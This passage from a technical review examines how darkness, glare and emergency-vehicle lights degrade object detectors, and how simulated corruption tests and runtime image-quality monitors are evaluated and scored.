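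The detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed high, even in the dark, when the flashing lights were off. Turning the lights on made little difference in daylight, but it made the scores vary widely in the dark. With the lights on, Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in the brightest video and 0.59 in the darkest.

A comparison of ordinary day and night images could not have shown this, because night images contain both darkness and bright lamps, and an average over them doesn't show which one lowers performance. The result fits how cameras work, since bright lamps degrade the image more at night than by day.

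In another trial, the researchers showed more directly that the lamps caused the changes. The detectors' confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times per second, the same frequency that a light sensor measured when pointed at the lamps in a laboratory. A passing cloud or a fault in the video compression was unlikely to produce changes at that frequency.

This control limits the result to a narrow range of conditions. A car five metres away fills much of the picture, but at 50 metres it would be a tenth as wide, and darkness alone might be enough to hide it. The lamps were also on the object itself, whereas a low sun or an oncoming headlight affects objects elsewhere in the picture.

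The lowest score in a video is also a limited measure. Faster R-CNN's score of 0.59 in this trial still counts as a detection at an operating threshold of 0.5, so the detector did not miss the car. The lowest score also depends on a single frame. A 30-second video at 24 frames per second has 720 frames, and the minimum does not show how many of them scored low.

The light readings are doubtful at the bright end. The first video is listed at 160,000 lux, well above the 100,000 or so of direct summer sun, yet the sun should already have been low, because darkness followed little more than two hours later. The meter may have been facing a lamp or a reflection. The order of the videos from bright to dark is still reliable, but the figures are too doubtful to set a limit in lux below which flashing lights become dangerous.

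Other trials in the same study show that the effect can be much larger. In images from the front camera of a Tesla Model 3, the detector SSD scored a car 0.98 in a frame with the emergency lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them on. The type of lamp also mattered. In images from a dashboard camera, Faster R-CNN scored the car above 0.9 in about 90% of frames under blue lights, but under red and blue lights it scored the car below 0.4 in a fifth of the frames.

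The researchers also ran detectors on YouTube videos of real emergency vehicles, where 71% of Faster R-CNN's detections and 51% of YOLOv3's scored above 0.5. These videos are far more varied than the tests with a parked Fiesta, but they don't show the same vehicles with the lights off, so the low scores could come partly from distance, poor video quality or unusual vehicle shapes.

### Which losses recur

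The six studies differ most in what changed along with the light.

| Study | Comparison | What else differed | Score in ordinary light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | Day-only and mixed training, tested at night | Almost nothing | Not reported |
| Pavlitska and colleagues | Day and night test images | Streets, traffic, object sizes | Reported |
| Li and colleagues | Day and night training, tested at night | Number of training images | Not reported |
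| *GIFT* | Clear day and clear night | Streets, traffic, object sizes | Reported |
| Gray and colleagues | Training with and without glare, tested in glare | Cameras, place, types of sign | Not reported |
| *PaniCar* | One car from daylight to darkness | Almost nothing | Reported, as confidence only |

The most consistent finding is that detectors trained only on daytime images perform worse at night. This held for all eight of Pavlitska and colleagues' detectors and for every row of the Night-Sunny comparison, with relative losses from 13% to 38%. Hashemi and colleagues' day-trained detector also lost a third of its mAP. Training with labelled night images raised the night score in every study that tried it.

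Nearly all of these results come from BDD100K, which also supplied the clear-day and clear-night images in Wu and Deng's benchmark. The results are therefore less independent than they look. They show that the loss recurs across detectors, but they give little evidence about other cameras, countries or headlights.

Training on images in ordinary light also seems to help detectors in difficult light. Adding day images to night training raised the night score, and adding LISA to GLARE raised the average in glare from 39.6 to 45.3. Both additions also made the training set larger, so the variety of light may not be the reason for the gains. A fair test would keep the number of training images fixed, as Xu did.

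A loss measured in one study does not reliably predict the loss in another. After training on both day and night images, Pavlitska and colleagues' detectors lost between 1% and 6% of their mAP at night, while Hashemi and colleagues' lost 21%, even though both teams used BDD100K and the same IoU threshold. The choice of detector, the share of night images in training and the selection of test images could all contribute to the difference.

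The ranking of classes also changes from one test to another. Motorcycles had by far the largest relative loss in the Night-Sunny comparison, but in Li and colleagues' test they gained only 1.6 points from night training, while trucks gained 8.1. The loss measures how much harder a class becomes to detect at night, whereas the gain measures how much of that difficulty training can remove.

None of the five studies that report mAP gives the number of objects missed at a fixed threshold. Taylor and colleagues set their threshold on clear-day images to hold the share of missed objects to a chosen limit. At night on BDD100K, the share missed was 1.4 to 1.8 times that limit, which cannot be calculated from any of the mAP losses above. The loss in mAP under low sun is unknown from these studies, because their only dataset of real sun glare has no score in ordinary light for comparison.

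## Tests with simulated darkness, glare and generated night images

GLARE has no ordinary-light score for comparison, and BDD100K's day and night images show different streets. Simulation avoids both problems by altering an existing photograph, so the same objects appear in both good and bad light and the original bounding boxes still apply. The image can also be darkened in steps to show the light level at which a detector begins to fail.

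The labels of a simulated set are also more complete, because annotators label the objects before the program adds the glare. However, recall on simulated images therefore includes objects that the program has completely erased, which no detector could find.

A simulated test is useful only if a detector's performance loss on altered images is related to its loss on real ones. That depends on how closely the program simulates the light, the lens and the sensor, and the best-known programs do so only loosely.

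### Fifteen corruptions and one average

In 2019, Michaelis and colleagues adapted 15 corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich had designed for image classifiers. They fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital effects such as compression. Each has five severity levels, so every test image yields 75 altered versions. The benchmark combines the 75 scores into a mean performance under corruption (mPC) and a relative performance under corruption (rPC):

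mPC = (1/15) · Σ over corruptions *c* of [(1/5) · Σ over severities *s* of *P*(*c*, *s*)]

rPC = mPC / *P*(clean)

Here *P*(*c*, *s*) is the detector's score under corruption *c* at severity *s*, and *P*(clean) is its score on the unaltered images. For the detector Faster R-CNN, the results were:

| Test images | Clean score | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC (IoU limit 0.5) | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% |
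| COCO | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |

The same detector kept a much smaller share of its score on Cityscapes street scenes than on COCO, although its scores on clean images from the two datasets were almost equal. The team suggests this is because Cityscapes has many small objects.

rPC can rise without any reduction in the loss itself. On COCO, a version of Faster R-CNN with a larger network scored 41.3 on clean images and 23.4 on corrupted ones. It lost 17.9 points, against 18.1 for the smaller version, but its rPC was 57% instead of 50% because it started from a higher score.

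Both averages are weak measures of robustness to lighting, because brightness is the only lighting change among the 15 corruptions and has one-fifteenth of the weight. A detector that failed completely on brightness and lost nothing on the other 14 corruptions would still have an rPC of 93%.

### Why the brightness corruption is neither night nor glare

The brightness corruption can't represent night because it only makes images brighter and adds no sensor noise. The code converts each pixel to hue, saturation and value, adds a constant between 0.1 and 0.5 to the value (on a scale from 0 to 1) and clips the result at 1.

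The corruption is also a poor imitation of glare, because it preserves the contrast that veiling glare reduces. At the third severity level, the code adds 0.3, or about 77 grey levels, so two grey surfaces with pixel values of 60 and 90 become 137 and 167, still 30 apart. Real stray light adds to the light that reaches the sensor, before the camera converts it to pixel values along a curve. Stray light strong enough to lift the first surface from 60 to 137 lifts the second only from 90 to about 150, leaving less than half of the difference. The corruption also brightens the whole picture uniformly, without adding a light source, streaks or ghosts.

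It resembles overexposure. At the strongest level, every grey pixel in the brighter half of the scale saturates, much as in the first frames after a camera leaves a tunnel.

### Equal severity levels, unequal damage

The severity levels are just numbers from 1 to 5, and level 3 of one corruption may change an image far more than level 3 of another. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured how much each level changes COCO's validation images. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

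PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / *d*)

where *d* is the root-mean-square difference between the pixel values of the original and the altered image. A PSNR of 20 dB corresponds to a difference of 25.5 grey levels, and a lower PSNR means a stronger change.

These measurements can be compared with the detector scores that Chhipa and colleagues published for the same family of corruptions on COCO. The table shows the results for OWL-ViT, which scored 26.4 on the unaltered images.

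| Level | Brightness: PSNR (dB) | Brightness: mAP | Gaussian noise: PSNR (dB) | Gaussian noise: mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.7 | 23.3 | 22.3 | 22.4 |
| 2 | 16.0 | 22.4 | 19.0 | 19.3 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 21.2 | 15.8 | 14.9 |
| 4 | 10.8 | 19.6 | 13.1 | 9.9 |
| 5 | 9.4 | 17.9 | 10.6 | 4.6 |

Brightness at level 4 and noise at level 5 change the pixels by almost the same amount, about 75 grey levels, but OWL-ViT scores 19.6 on the brightened images and 4.6 on the noisy ones. Michaelis and colleagues similarly found in 2019 that corruptions with a larger pixel difference tended, if anything, to reduce the detector's performance slightly less. Brightness and fog change every pixel but keep the local pattern of edges, while noise breaks it up.

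Comparisons with the unaltered images are less certain than comparisons between corruptions. OWL-ViT scored 27.3 on lightly compressed images, higher than on the originals, so its baseline may be slightly too low. Under brightness, YOLO-World, another detector in the same study, fell sharply from 33.5 at level 1 to 27.0 at level 2, then by only about one point per level. Its fog scores followed a similar pattern, falling from 29.8 to 22.6 and then to 21.5. The team may have run the first level with different settings, so YOLO-World's decline is hard to interpret.

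Becker and colleagues sorted 59 image-altering operations from three software collections by cause (environment, sensor and optics, image processing, or data transfer) and by visible effect, such as noise, blur or a change of exposure. They then ran YOLOv10 on the altered images, and used YOLOv9, YOLO11 and RT-DETR to check whether other designs behave alike. At the same level number, corruptions from robustness research generally reduced YOLOv10's performance more than distortions from research on how people judge picture quality. However, the same level number can mean different amounts of change. At level 3, one "brighten" operation has a PSNR of 12.9 dB and another has 17.6 dB, so the first changes the pixels by about 1.7 times as much.

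Some operations hardly change the image. One version of impulse noise has a PSNR of 50 dB at all five levels, the value that the software assigns to practically unchanged images. Any detector would appear robust to this noise, so it makes sense to measure how much the images change before trusting a robustness score.

The 59 tests include lens obstructions, dead pixels, broken cables and one operation that darkens the image. None of them simulates lens flare, low sun or a night scene with lamps, so a detector could pass all 59 without being tested under the conditions in GLARE.

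### Darkness in linear light

A more physically realistic simulation of darkness reduces the light itself, so it must first undo the camera's tone curve. Raising the pixel values to a power of about 2.2 roughly does this. Halving every pixel value in the original image therefore imitates a loss of about 2.2 stops rather than one.

AegisBench, the unreviewed preprint by Vinaykumar and Kamasani on detectors for search-and-rescue drones, darkens its images in linear light. At its strongest level, a mid-grey pixel with a value of 128 goes through these steps:

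1. **Decode.** (128/255)^2.2 = 0.22, so the pixel received 22% of the maximum light.
2. **Reduce the light.** Multiplying by 0.045 leaves 0.0099. That is a loss of −log₂(0.045) = 4.47 stops.
3. **Shift the colour.** Red falls by 8% and blue rises by 6%, to imitate twilight.
4. **Add noise.** One part grows with the signal, like photon noise. The other, the read noise, has a fixed size of 0.028.
5. **Encode.** Raising the result to the power 1/2.2 and multiplying by 255 gives a pixel value of about 31, apart from the noise and the colour shift.

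The program has to add noise after it darkens the image. If it added the noise first, darkening would shrink the noise along with the signal, leaving a dark image with little noise.

The three levels differ more in noise than in brightness:

| Exposure loss | Light kept | Mid-grey pixel after darkening | Read noise relative to the mid-grey signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 stops | 33% | 77 | 0.14 |
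| 2.94 stops | 13% | 51 | 0.63 |
| 4.47 stops | 4.5% | 31 | 2.8 |

Vinaykumar and Kamasani describe the last level as a dim dusk exposure. Its brightness fits that description, but its noise seems much too strong. The last column assumes that the read noise is measured on the same 0-to-1 scale as the light, as the order of the steps implies. On a sensor that holds 10,000 electrons per pixel, a read noise of 0.028 would be 280 electrons, whereas 5 is more typical. With 5 electrons, the mid-grey pixel would still have a signal-to-noise ratio of about 9, compared with at most 0.35 in the simulation.

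The published image statistics support this. Average brightness should have fallen by about 38% from the second level to the third, but it fell by only 23%. This is probably because the program cuts off noise that would push pixels below black but keeps noise that brightens them, which makes dark areas lighter. The third level therefore shows dusk as an exceptionally noisy camera would record it. The paper lists as an open question whether the loss of light, the noise or the colour shift reduces detection performance most.

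### What happened to the drone detectors

AegisBench uses two image collections, HERIDAL and SARD. HERIDAL contains high-altitude photographs of wilderness, with 337 people in 101 test images. SARD contains drone footage, shot from lower altitude, of actors playing injured or lost people, with 1,097 people in 862 test images. Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained three detectors on each collection and kept the threshold that was best on unaltered validation images. The table gives recall.

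| Collection and detector | Unaltered | 1.60 stops | 2.94 stops | 4.47 stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERIDAL, Faster R-CNN | 0.745 | 0.451 | 0.110 | 0 |
| HERIDAL, RT-DETR | 0.792 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HERIDAL, YOLOv11 | 0.769 | 0.047 | 0 | 0 |
| SARD, Faster R-CNN | 0.879 | 0.419 | 0.077 | 0 |
| SARD, RT-DETR | 0.888 | 0.260 | 0.013 | 0 |
| SARD, YOLOv11 | 0.891 | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0 |

All three detectors found nobody at the strongest level. Their mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 was also at most 0.010 there, so a badly placed confidence threshold doesn't explain the failure. Neither does one unlucky training run, because YOLOv11 trained with three different random seeds had a recall between 0.184 and 0.234 on SARD at the mildest level and zero each time at the strongest.

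The mildest level of darkening is more informative. On the same HERIDAL images darkened to this level, Faster R-CNN found 45% of the people and RT-DETR found none, so RT-DETR missed people who were still recognisable. RT-DETR had been the best of the three detectors on unaltered images, so choosing by daylight score would have selected the detector that failed first in this simulation.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained the SARD detectors further on a set that contained each image twice, once unaltered and once darkened by 1.60 or 2.94 stops. Recall at 4.47 stops, a level that the training never included, rose from zero to 0.188 for YOLOv11, 0.121 for Faster R-CNN and 0.059 for RT-DETR. Some usable information therefore remained in these images despite the very strong noise, presumably because a person covers enough pixels to average some of it out. It is unclear from this experiment whether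 the retrained detectors missed the other people because the images held too little information or because the detectors failed to use it.

The darkened images also leave out much of what happens at dusk, such as the motion blur caused by longer exposures. AegisBench applies blur as a separate corruption, never together with darkening, and scales it with the size of the image. At the strongest level, the smear is 100 pixels long in HERIDAL and 16 in SARD, although most people in both collections are of similar size in pixels. Recall fell to almost zero on HERIDAL and to between 0.33 and 0.48 on SARD. The paper acknowledges that this difference reflects the scaling rule more than altitude or the detectors.

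### Two people out of 759

To compare the simulation with real darkness, Vinaykumar and Kamasani took the 300 darkest images from a test set of VisDrone, a collection of drone photographs, and confirmed by eye that each showed dusk or night. The YOLOv11 detector trained on SARD found 2 of the 759 labelled people, a recall of 0.003, which is close to the recall of zero in simulated darkness.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks. VisDrone's night images show lit city streets with small pedestrians, while SARD shows actors lying or sitting in open country. The detector may well do badly on VisDrone in daylight too, and the study has no daytime score to rule that out. If daytime recall were 0.05, darkness could have lowered it by at most five points, whereas a daytime recall of 0.80 would make darkness the likely cause of the poor night result. The real images also have no measured exposure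 loss, so it is unclear which of the three simulated levels they should match.

The retrained YOLOv11 was a second test of the simulation, and here the result is clearer. In simulated darkness, the extra training had raised recall from zero to 0.188. On the real night images the detector found 4 people instead of 2. It had learned to cope with the program's version of darkness, with its particular noise and its missing street lamps, and almost none of that carried over. (The change of scenery could have swamped a real improvement, but then the VisDrone images are no support for the simulated zero either.)

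### Simulated glare

AegisBench also simulates glare like that of sun on floodwater. The program generates a random pattern, turns its peaks into white patches and surrounds them with a soft halo. On SARD, Faster R-CNN's recall fell from 0.879 to 0.842, 0.768 and 0.629 at the three levels of glare, relative losses of 4%, 13% and 28%. The other two detectors lost about as much. At the strongest level, Faster R-CNN also drew 655 false boxes, compared with 33 on the unaltered images.

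Saturated pixels make up 1.2% of the image at the first level, 1.8% at the second and 19% at the third, so the larger drop at the third level may simply reflect the tenfold increase in saturated area.

These patches represent reflections in the scene. To simulate a low sun or a headlight shining into the lens, a program would have to add the veil, streaks and ghosts to the light of the clean picture, shorten the exposure as the camera would, and then add noise and clip. With the 13-fold shorter exposure of Zhou and colleagues' phone, and no extra gain, a mid-grey pixel of 128 away from the flare would drop to about 40. A program that pastes a flare onto a normally exposed photograph leaves that pixel at 128, which makes objects in the rest of the scene too easy to detect.

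Researchers could test how well simulated sun glare predicts the real loss in detection by driving past the same parked cars at noon and again in evening glare. They would then add simulated glare to the noon images, run the detector on them, and check whether it misses the same cars as in the evening images.

### Night images from a generator

Researchers can also train a network to turn day images into night images, without modelling the physics. Hashemi and colleagues at the software company Kitware used CycleGAN-Turbo, which builds on a network that generates images from text. It learns from separate sets of day and night images, which need not show the same places. During training, converting an image to night and back must restore the original, which keeps streets and cars roughly where they were. The boxes from the day image can then serve as labels for the night image.

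The team converted BDD100K day images from its test set and ran two Faster R-CNN detectors on them. One detector was trained on 5,000 day images and the other on 5,000 day images plus 5,000 night images. Neither was trained on generated images. The scores are mAP@0.5.

| Training images | Real day | Generated night | Real night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.526 | 0.372 | 0.354 |
| Day and night | 0.517 | 0.411 | 0.411 |

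The much lower 0.073 reported beside these figures is the wildlife classifier's F1, not a detection score. The detector's score of 0.354 and relative loss of 33% are close to other results on BDD100K. Xu's day-trained detector scored 0.318 at night, and Michaelis and colleagues measured a relative loss of 28% for their Faster R-CNN.

At first sight, the generator's predictions were very good. It predicted a loss of 0.154 for the day-trained detector, against a real loss of 0.172, and its prediction for the other detector was correct to three decimal places. Adding generated night images also corrected the misleading ranking from the original test set, on which the day-trained detector had scored slightly higher. With those images added, it scored 0.403 and the other detector 0.417.

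One reason to doubt that the generated images predict the loss because they resemble night is that they keep the daytime scenes, while the real night images show other streets and other traffic. The real loss therefore includes the effect of different content. Even if the generated images imitated the light perfectly, the two losses should differ by that effect, and there is no reason to expect it to be zero.

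The other comes from a control experiment in the paper's appendix. The team applied the generator trained on wildlife cameras, whose night pictures are mostly greyscale infrared, to the driving images. Based on a comparison of image features, the converted images resembled real night driving less than the original day images did. The detectors scored 0.366 and 0.409 on the converted images, almost the same as on the proper night images, so a loss of this size apparently doesn't require realistic night images. Hashemi and colleagues suspect that their generator's limited resolution removes fine detail, which would lower the score whatever the picture shows.

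For the wildlife classifiers, the choice of generator mattered a great deal:

| F1 on wildlife pictures | Trained on day | Trained on day and night | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real night | 0.073 | 0.445 | 0.372 |
| Night from the wildlife generator | 0.100 | 0.452 | 0.352 |
| Night from the driving generator | 0.282 | 0.341 | 0.059 |

Depending on the generator, the predicted scores can be close to the real ones or can make the day-trained classifier seem almost four times as good as it is. A tester who had only the generated images would see a plausible drop with either generator.

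A generator of this kind saves the work of labelling night images, but someone still has to record at night because the generator is trained on real night images. Its output also keeps the contents of the daytime scene, so the pavements are as crowded as they were at noon. The team reports that the generator has trouble removing daytime shadows.

### Predicting the loss and ranking detectors

In the last row of that table, the loss measured on generated pictures is badly wrong, but the better classifier still ranks first. Estimating the size of a loss and ranking models are separate uses of a simulated test, and each needs its own evidence. A safety case needs the size of the loss, because a detector that misses 40% of pedestrians at night is unacceptable even if every competitor misses more. A buyer choosing between two products can use a test that gets the size wrong if it ranks them correctly.

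The experiments by Michaelis and colleagues can be used to check the order. They trained Faster R-CNN in three ways: on ordinary images, on copies with textures taken from paintings, and on both together. They did this with Cityscapes to test the detector on 15 corruptions, and with daytime images from BDD100K to test it on real night images.

| Training images | Corrupted Cityscapes: mPC | Corrupted Cityscapes: rPC | Real night: AP | Real night: share of day score |
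|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.2 | 33% | 21.5 | 72% |
| Painted | 14.7 | 52% | 16.8 | 70% |
| Both | 17.2 | 47% | 22.5 | 75% |

Training on both kinds of image gives the highest absolute score in both tests, which supports the team's view that robustness to artificial corruptions is connected to robustness to real changes. The rest of the ranking differs between the tests, and training on painted images alone gives the best rPC under corruption but the worst result at night on either measure. Adding painted images also helped less at night, raising the score by 5% on real night images compared with 41% on corrupted street scenes. Most of the 15 corruptions have nothing to do with darkness, so a closer match between their average and the night results would have been surprising.

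The generated night images ranked both pairs of models correctly, but with only two comparisons, random guessing would do the same one time in four. Each pair also consisted of one model trained on night images and one that was not, so the correct ranking was easy to predict. Comparing two products whose suppliers both "include night data" would be a much harder test. The driving images suggest some caution there, because the generated images showed a gap of 0.039 between the detectors when the real gap was 0.057.

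To find out what a simulator can be used for, a team can run six or more trained detectors on simulated images and on a modest set of labelled real images from the same camera, ideally of the same places. If the simulated performance loss is always about two-thirds of the real loss, for example, multiplying it by 1.5 corrects it. If the ratio varies but both sets of images rank the detectors in the same order, the simulator can be used only for ranking. Six detectors can be ranked in 720 ways, so the two rankings would be very unlikely to match exactly by chance.

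The check holds only for detectors that have not trained on the simulator's output. The retrained YOLOv11 greatly improves on the original in AegisBench's simulated test, where recall rises from zero to 0.188. A developer who used the same program for training and testing would have reported that figure without testing the detector on the 759 people in the real night images.

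## Detecting harmful light while the system is running

Once a detector is in use, nobody labels the objects it should have found, so its recall and precision cannot be measured. A runtime monitor has to recognise harmful light from data the system already has: the images, the detector's output, the camera settings and readings from any other sensors.

### What is knowable without labels

A monitor that receives only unlabelled images can detect a change in light, but it can't determine whether the detector's answers are wrong. For example, a white patch may be sky, or it may hide a car. Monitors therefore measure signs that tend to accompany failure, such as unusual images, glare or unstable bounding boxes. Measuring how closely these signs accompany failure requires labelled tests before release.

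Some misses can be identified later. If the detector first finds a parked car at 30 metres, the car must also have been there at 80 metres, so developers can go back through the recording and count the frames in which the detector missed it. Radar can also reveal a miss by detecting an obstacle where the detector drew no box. However, the first check cannot reveal objects that the detector never finds, and radar also picks up harmless metal such as drain covers.

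### Comparing batches of image features

A batch test compares recent images with a reference batch from conditions in which the detector works. It usually compares features, the numbers a network layer calculates from each image, because pixel values change with every small camera movement.

A common measure of the difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a kernel, a formula for the similarity of two feature vectors *a* and *b*, for example

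*k*(*a*, *b*) = exp(−‖*a* − *b*‖² / (2*s*²))

where *s* sets the distance at which similarity fades. Identical vectors have a similarity of 1, and distant ones a similarity near 0. If *x* and *x*′ are different images from the reference batch, and *y* and *y*′ different images from the new batch, then

MMD² = mean *k*(*x*, *x*′) + mean *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 · mean *k*(*x*, *y*)

If the average similarity is 0.60 within the reference batch, 0.70 within the new batch and 0.50 between them, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.30. MMD gets its name from an equivalent definition, in which it is the largest difference in mean between the two distributions for any function of the features in a family fixed by the kernel. With the kernel above, MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical.

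Two finite batches always differ a little, so the test also has to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce. It pools the images, splits them at random into two new batches, recalculates MMD² and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value as large as the original batches did, the test reports a shift. At that threshold, a test that runs every minute raises about three false alarms an hour when nothing has changed.

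Batch tests are poor at detecting rare glare. If a share *w* of the new images has glare and the rest match the reference, MMD² is *w*² times its value for a batch in which every image has glare. If that value is 0.30, as above, and 1% of the new images have glare, MMD² is 0.00003. Chance alone produces values on the order of 1/*n* for batches of *n* independent images, or about 0.001 for 1,000 images, so detecting this shift would take tens of thousands of images.

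The test can also miss damage confined to a small part of each picture, such as a saturated patch over a pedestrian, because the features usually average over the whole image. It can also raise an alarm when the detector is working well, for instance after the first snowfall or in a new town. Even an ordinary street can trigger an alarm, because successive frames of one street resemble each other far more than they resemble a reference batch from many streets, and random splitting treats them as independent. Batch tests are therefore better suited to checking a fleet's recordings each week than to warning a driver.

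### Finding the glare itself

Glare segmentation uses a neural network to label each pixel in a single frame as glare or not. The network learns from images in which people have outlined the glare. A simpler version marks all saturated pixels, but it can't distinguish the sun's flare from a sunlit white van.

The share of the road ahead that glare covers, particularly within stopping distance, is a more useful alarm signal than the total area of glare. Total area is a poor signal because it doesn't show whether the glare hides anything important. In an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels that covers 60°, a car 60 metres ahead takes up about 50 by 42 pixels, or 0.1% of the picture. A patch of glare that size can hide the car completely, while glare over 20% of the picture may do no harm if it is all in the sky.

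Veiling glare has no clear edge, so annotators will disagree about where it ends. Even a perfect outline would miss some affected areas, because a low sun also shortens the exposure, which can leave a pedestrian too dark to detect in a part of the image with no glare. The camera already records exposure time and gain, which can reveal this problem. The monitor also gives no warning in plain darkness, because there is no glare to find.

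False alarms come from bright objects that the detector handles well, such as street lamps, wet road markings and the sun above an empty road. Checking the outline against the sun's calculated position removes some of them, but also removes real alarms caused by headlights. A segmentation network's test score, usually the overlap between its outline and the annotator's, doesn't measure how well it predicts missed objects.

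### Measuring the distance from clear images

Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, trained a small network to measure how damaged an image is, which neither batch tests nor glare outlines do directly. The network condenses features from several layers of an existing detector into one vector of length 1 for the whole image. It uses several layers because noise mainly affects the early ones and severe damage reaches the later ones.

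Training makes the vector depend on the damage rather than the scene. The program applies the same random sequence of blur, noise, compression or other damage to two unrelated clear images, such as a kitchen and a street. Training pulls their two vectors together and pushes them away from the vectors of images with different damage. The program also shrinks and then enlarges some of the damaged images, which removes more detail without changing the scene, so the network has to distinguish similar kinds of damage. Leaving out these harder examples lowered the monitor's score most at severe damage. The "manifold" in the title is the resulting arrangement of vectors by type and strength of damage.

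The average vector *μ* of clear training images serves as the reference. For a new image with vector *z*, the score is

*S* = 1 − *z* · *μ*

If both vectors have length 1, the score *S* is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. An angle of 20° gives a score of 0.06, and an angle of 60° gives 0.50. The monitor raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a limit, which developers set using clear validation images to get the false-alarm rate they want. In the main experiments, the monitor runs alongside the detector and doesn't change its boxes. Training one network for both detection and monitoring creates a conflict, because detectors learn to ignore the changes in image quality that the monitor has to respond to.

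Becker and colleagues tested the monitor on COCO images with the corruptions that Michaelis and colleagues had used. The table gives the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) in per cent. This is the probability that the monitor gives a random corrupted image a higher score than a random clear one, and guessing would give 50%.

| Monitor | Mildest damage | Middle level | Strongest damage |
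|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation distance (YOLOv10-m) | 88.6 | 89.8 | 97.1 |
| Distance from clear images in an image-quality network (ARNIQA) | 73.6 | 80.6 | 85.7 |
| Histograms of the detector's features | 64.4 | 77.8 | 86.2 |
| Distance to the nearest clear images in feature space | 65.9 | 72.1 | 78.9 |
| Confidence of the top three boxes (RetinaNet) | 52.9 | 61.5 | 77.7 |

Detection confidence was little better than guessing at the mildest level. A more basic flaw is that severe damage can make all the boxes disappear, and the detector's output then looks the same as it would for an empty road.

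The method did well on five other image collections without retraining, including driving images from KITTI (94.2 to 98.5) and drone images from VisDrone (83.7 to 96.8). The damage in these images was also artificial. On real snow, fog and rain, the AUROC ranged from about 64 to 97, and it was higher when the training included simulated weather. These tests used only weather with a strong visible effect, so including mild cases would probably lower the scores. None of the real-image tests involved glare or compared day with night.

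A monitor with an AUROC of 97 is also less useful as an alarm than that figure suggests. Suppose the scores of clear and damaged images follow two bell curves of equal width, and the limit allows false alarms on 2% of clear images. With an AUROC of 97.1, the monitor then flags 74% of the damaged images. At 88.6 it flags 36%, and at 77, which is well within the range for real weather, it flags only 16%. Flagging 95% would require an AUROC of about 99.6.

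The monitor can measure image damage correctly and still mispredict whether the detector will fail. Becker and colleagues state that objects in a degraded image may remain detectable and that detectors also fail in clear images, for example on an unfamiliar object. Noise lowered OWL-ViT's score far more than an equally large change in brightness did, so a single distance limit can produce false alarms for brightness and miss failures caused by noise. The limit may need to be reset for a new camera, and the monitor may need to be retrained for a new detector.

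### Estimating mAP from the stability of boxes

Box stability is closer to the detector's task than image quality is. The detector processes each image twice, once normally and once with a random part of its features set to zero. Box stability is the average IoU between paired boxes from the two runs. If the evidence for an object is strong, losing a few features should hardly move its box, but a box based on faint edges may shift a lot.

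Stability is not yet an mAP. To convert it, developers need labelled image sets from many conditions, for which they calculate both numbers and fit a line. If sets with a stability of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 have an mAP of 30, 40 and 50, the line is

estimated mAP = 100 · stability − 40

An unlabelled set of evening images with a stability of 0.75 then gets an estimate of 35. The estimate applies to the whole set, not a single frame, and assumes that evening images follow the same line as the labelled sets.

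The assumption fails when glare hides objects completely. Suppose ten cars are on the road and a saturated patch hides six of them. The detector finds the other four in both runs, with an average IoU of 0.92, and the formula gives an mAP of 52. Recall is only 0.40, but the six missing cars don't lower the stability score because they have no boxes to compare. A false box around a sharp reflection can also be as stable as a correct one.

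Distant traffic has the opposite effect. A one-pixel sideways shift lowers the IoU to 0.82 for a box 10 pixels wide, but only to 0.98 for a box 100 pixels wide. Stability can therefore fall on a motorway simply because the cars are farther away, even if the detector finds them all. Comparing boxes of similar size reduces this error. Running the detector twice doubles the computation, so a car might do it only for a sample of frames.

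### Scoring a monitor

Testing any of these monitors requires labelled recordings, and the first decision is what counts as a failure. One possible definition is a frame in which the detector misses an object in the car's path within stopping distance. Labelling frames as "glare" or "no glare" is easier, but the resulting score can be misleading.

Suppose glare occurs in 1% of frames, and a monitor has a sensitivity of 95% (it flags 95% of frames with glare) and a false-alarm rate of 2% (it flags 2% of the others). In 10,000 frames, the counts are:

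| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No glare | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 alarms (32%) are correct. Most are false because frames without glare outnumber frames with glare 99 to 1. If half the test frames had glare, 98% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct, so a supplier's figure for correct alarms means little without the share of test frames that had glare. Developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.96%, without losing sensitivity, for half the alarms on this road to be correct.

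Now suppose the detector fails in 40 of the 100 glare frames and in 60 of the frames without glare, perhaps because objects are dark or partly hidden. If the monitor is equally likely to flag a glare frame whether or not the detector fails in it, it flags 38 of the 40 failures with glare. It also flags about one of the 60 failures without glare, by chance. The monitor therefore finds 95% of the glare frames but misses 61% of all failures, and only 39 of its 293 alarms (13%) coincide with a failure.

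Counting frames also exaggerates the number of separate alarms, because a false alarm often lasts for many frames. Drivers experience those frames as a single episode, so a report should give the number of false alarms per hour of driving and the share of failure episodes in which the monitor raised an alarm. Many monitors require several positive frames in a row before they warn. At 30 frames per second, requiring 15 frames removes brief false alarms but delays a correct warning by half a second.

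Warning time is the third quantity to measure. At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), a monitor that needs one second to recognise glare and a driver who needs four seconds to respond use up

25 · (1 + 4) = 125 metres

before the driver acts. Braking at 7 m/s² takes another 45 metres, so the car needs about 170 metres in all. If glare hides a stopped vehicle 100 metres ahead, the monitor can recognise the problem correctly and still warn too late.

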